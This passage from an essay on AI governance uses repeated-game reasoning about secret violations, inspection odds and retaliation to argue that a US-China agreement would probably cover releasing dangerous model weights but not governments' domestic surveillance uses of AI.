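If a company publishes forbidden weights, everyone can see the breach, but Özcan and colleagues point out that nobody can recall the files. Outsiders may never find out that a company or ministry is abusing a closed model, though the abuser can stop at any time. These patterns generally hold, but there are exceptions. Somebody might leak weights anonymously, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model, or pass them privately to a criminal gang. Abuses of closed models sometimes come to light, usually through a leak or a quarrel, or because the company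 discloses them, as Anthropic did with Fable's hidden limits. Some of these abuses also can't be undone, if they leave a ruler in control of the courts and the army.

The difference in visibility affects how well threats of retaliation work. Suppose that a state can secretly break the rule in the harsher version of the game, where breaking it alone scores 4. The state gets 4 every year until its rival finds out, and 1 every year after that. If w is again the weight it gives to next year, it will keep the rule only if the yearly chance of discovery is at least (1 − w) ÷ 2w. That minimum is 50% for a government that cares half as much about next year as about this one, and under 6% for a more patient government with a w of 0.9. Even fairly weak inspections could therefore deter a patient government from secretly training a forbidden model, though they would do much less to deter a leader who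 expects to lose power within months.

A state will also retaliate only if the violation matters to it. China would care if the United States secretly built a more powerful weapon, but it would lose nothing if an American agency used a closed model to spy on Americans. The United States would likewise lose little from another Chinese police system, even if it objected loudly. Neither government has much reason to demand inspections of such uses, because it would have to open its own security services to inspection in return. An agreement between them is therefore most likely to cover the release of models that threaten both and to leave out how each uses AI against its own people.

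Such an agreement could still prevent a pandemic, and that might be reason enough to sign it. But the score of 3 for mutual restraint covers only what the two governments get, not what their citizens lose. If both governments restrict open weights, dissidents in either country have fewer models they can run without a company or ministry watching. A treaty on publication would need protections that don't depend on the rival power, such as courts that can see secret contracts, inspectors who answer to a legislature, and laws that protect employees who report hidden uses. The United States has some of these protections, and the Anthropic case showed that they sometimes work. China has no independent court where a developer or citizen could invoke them.
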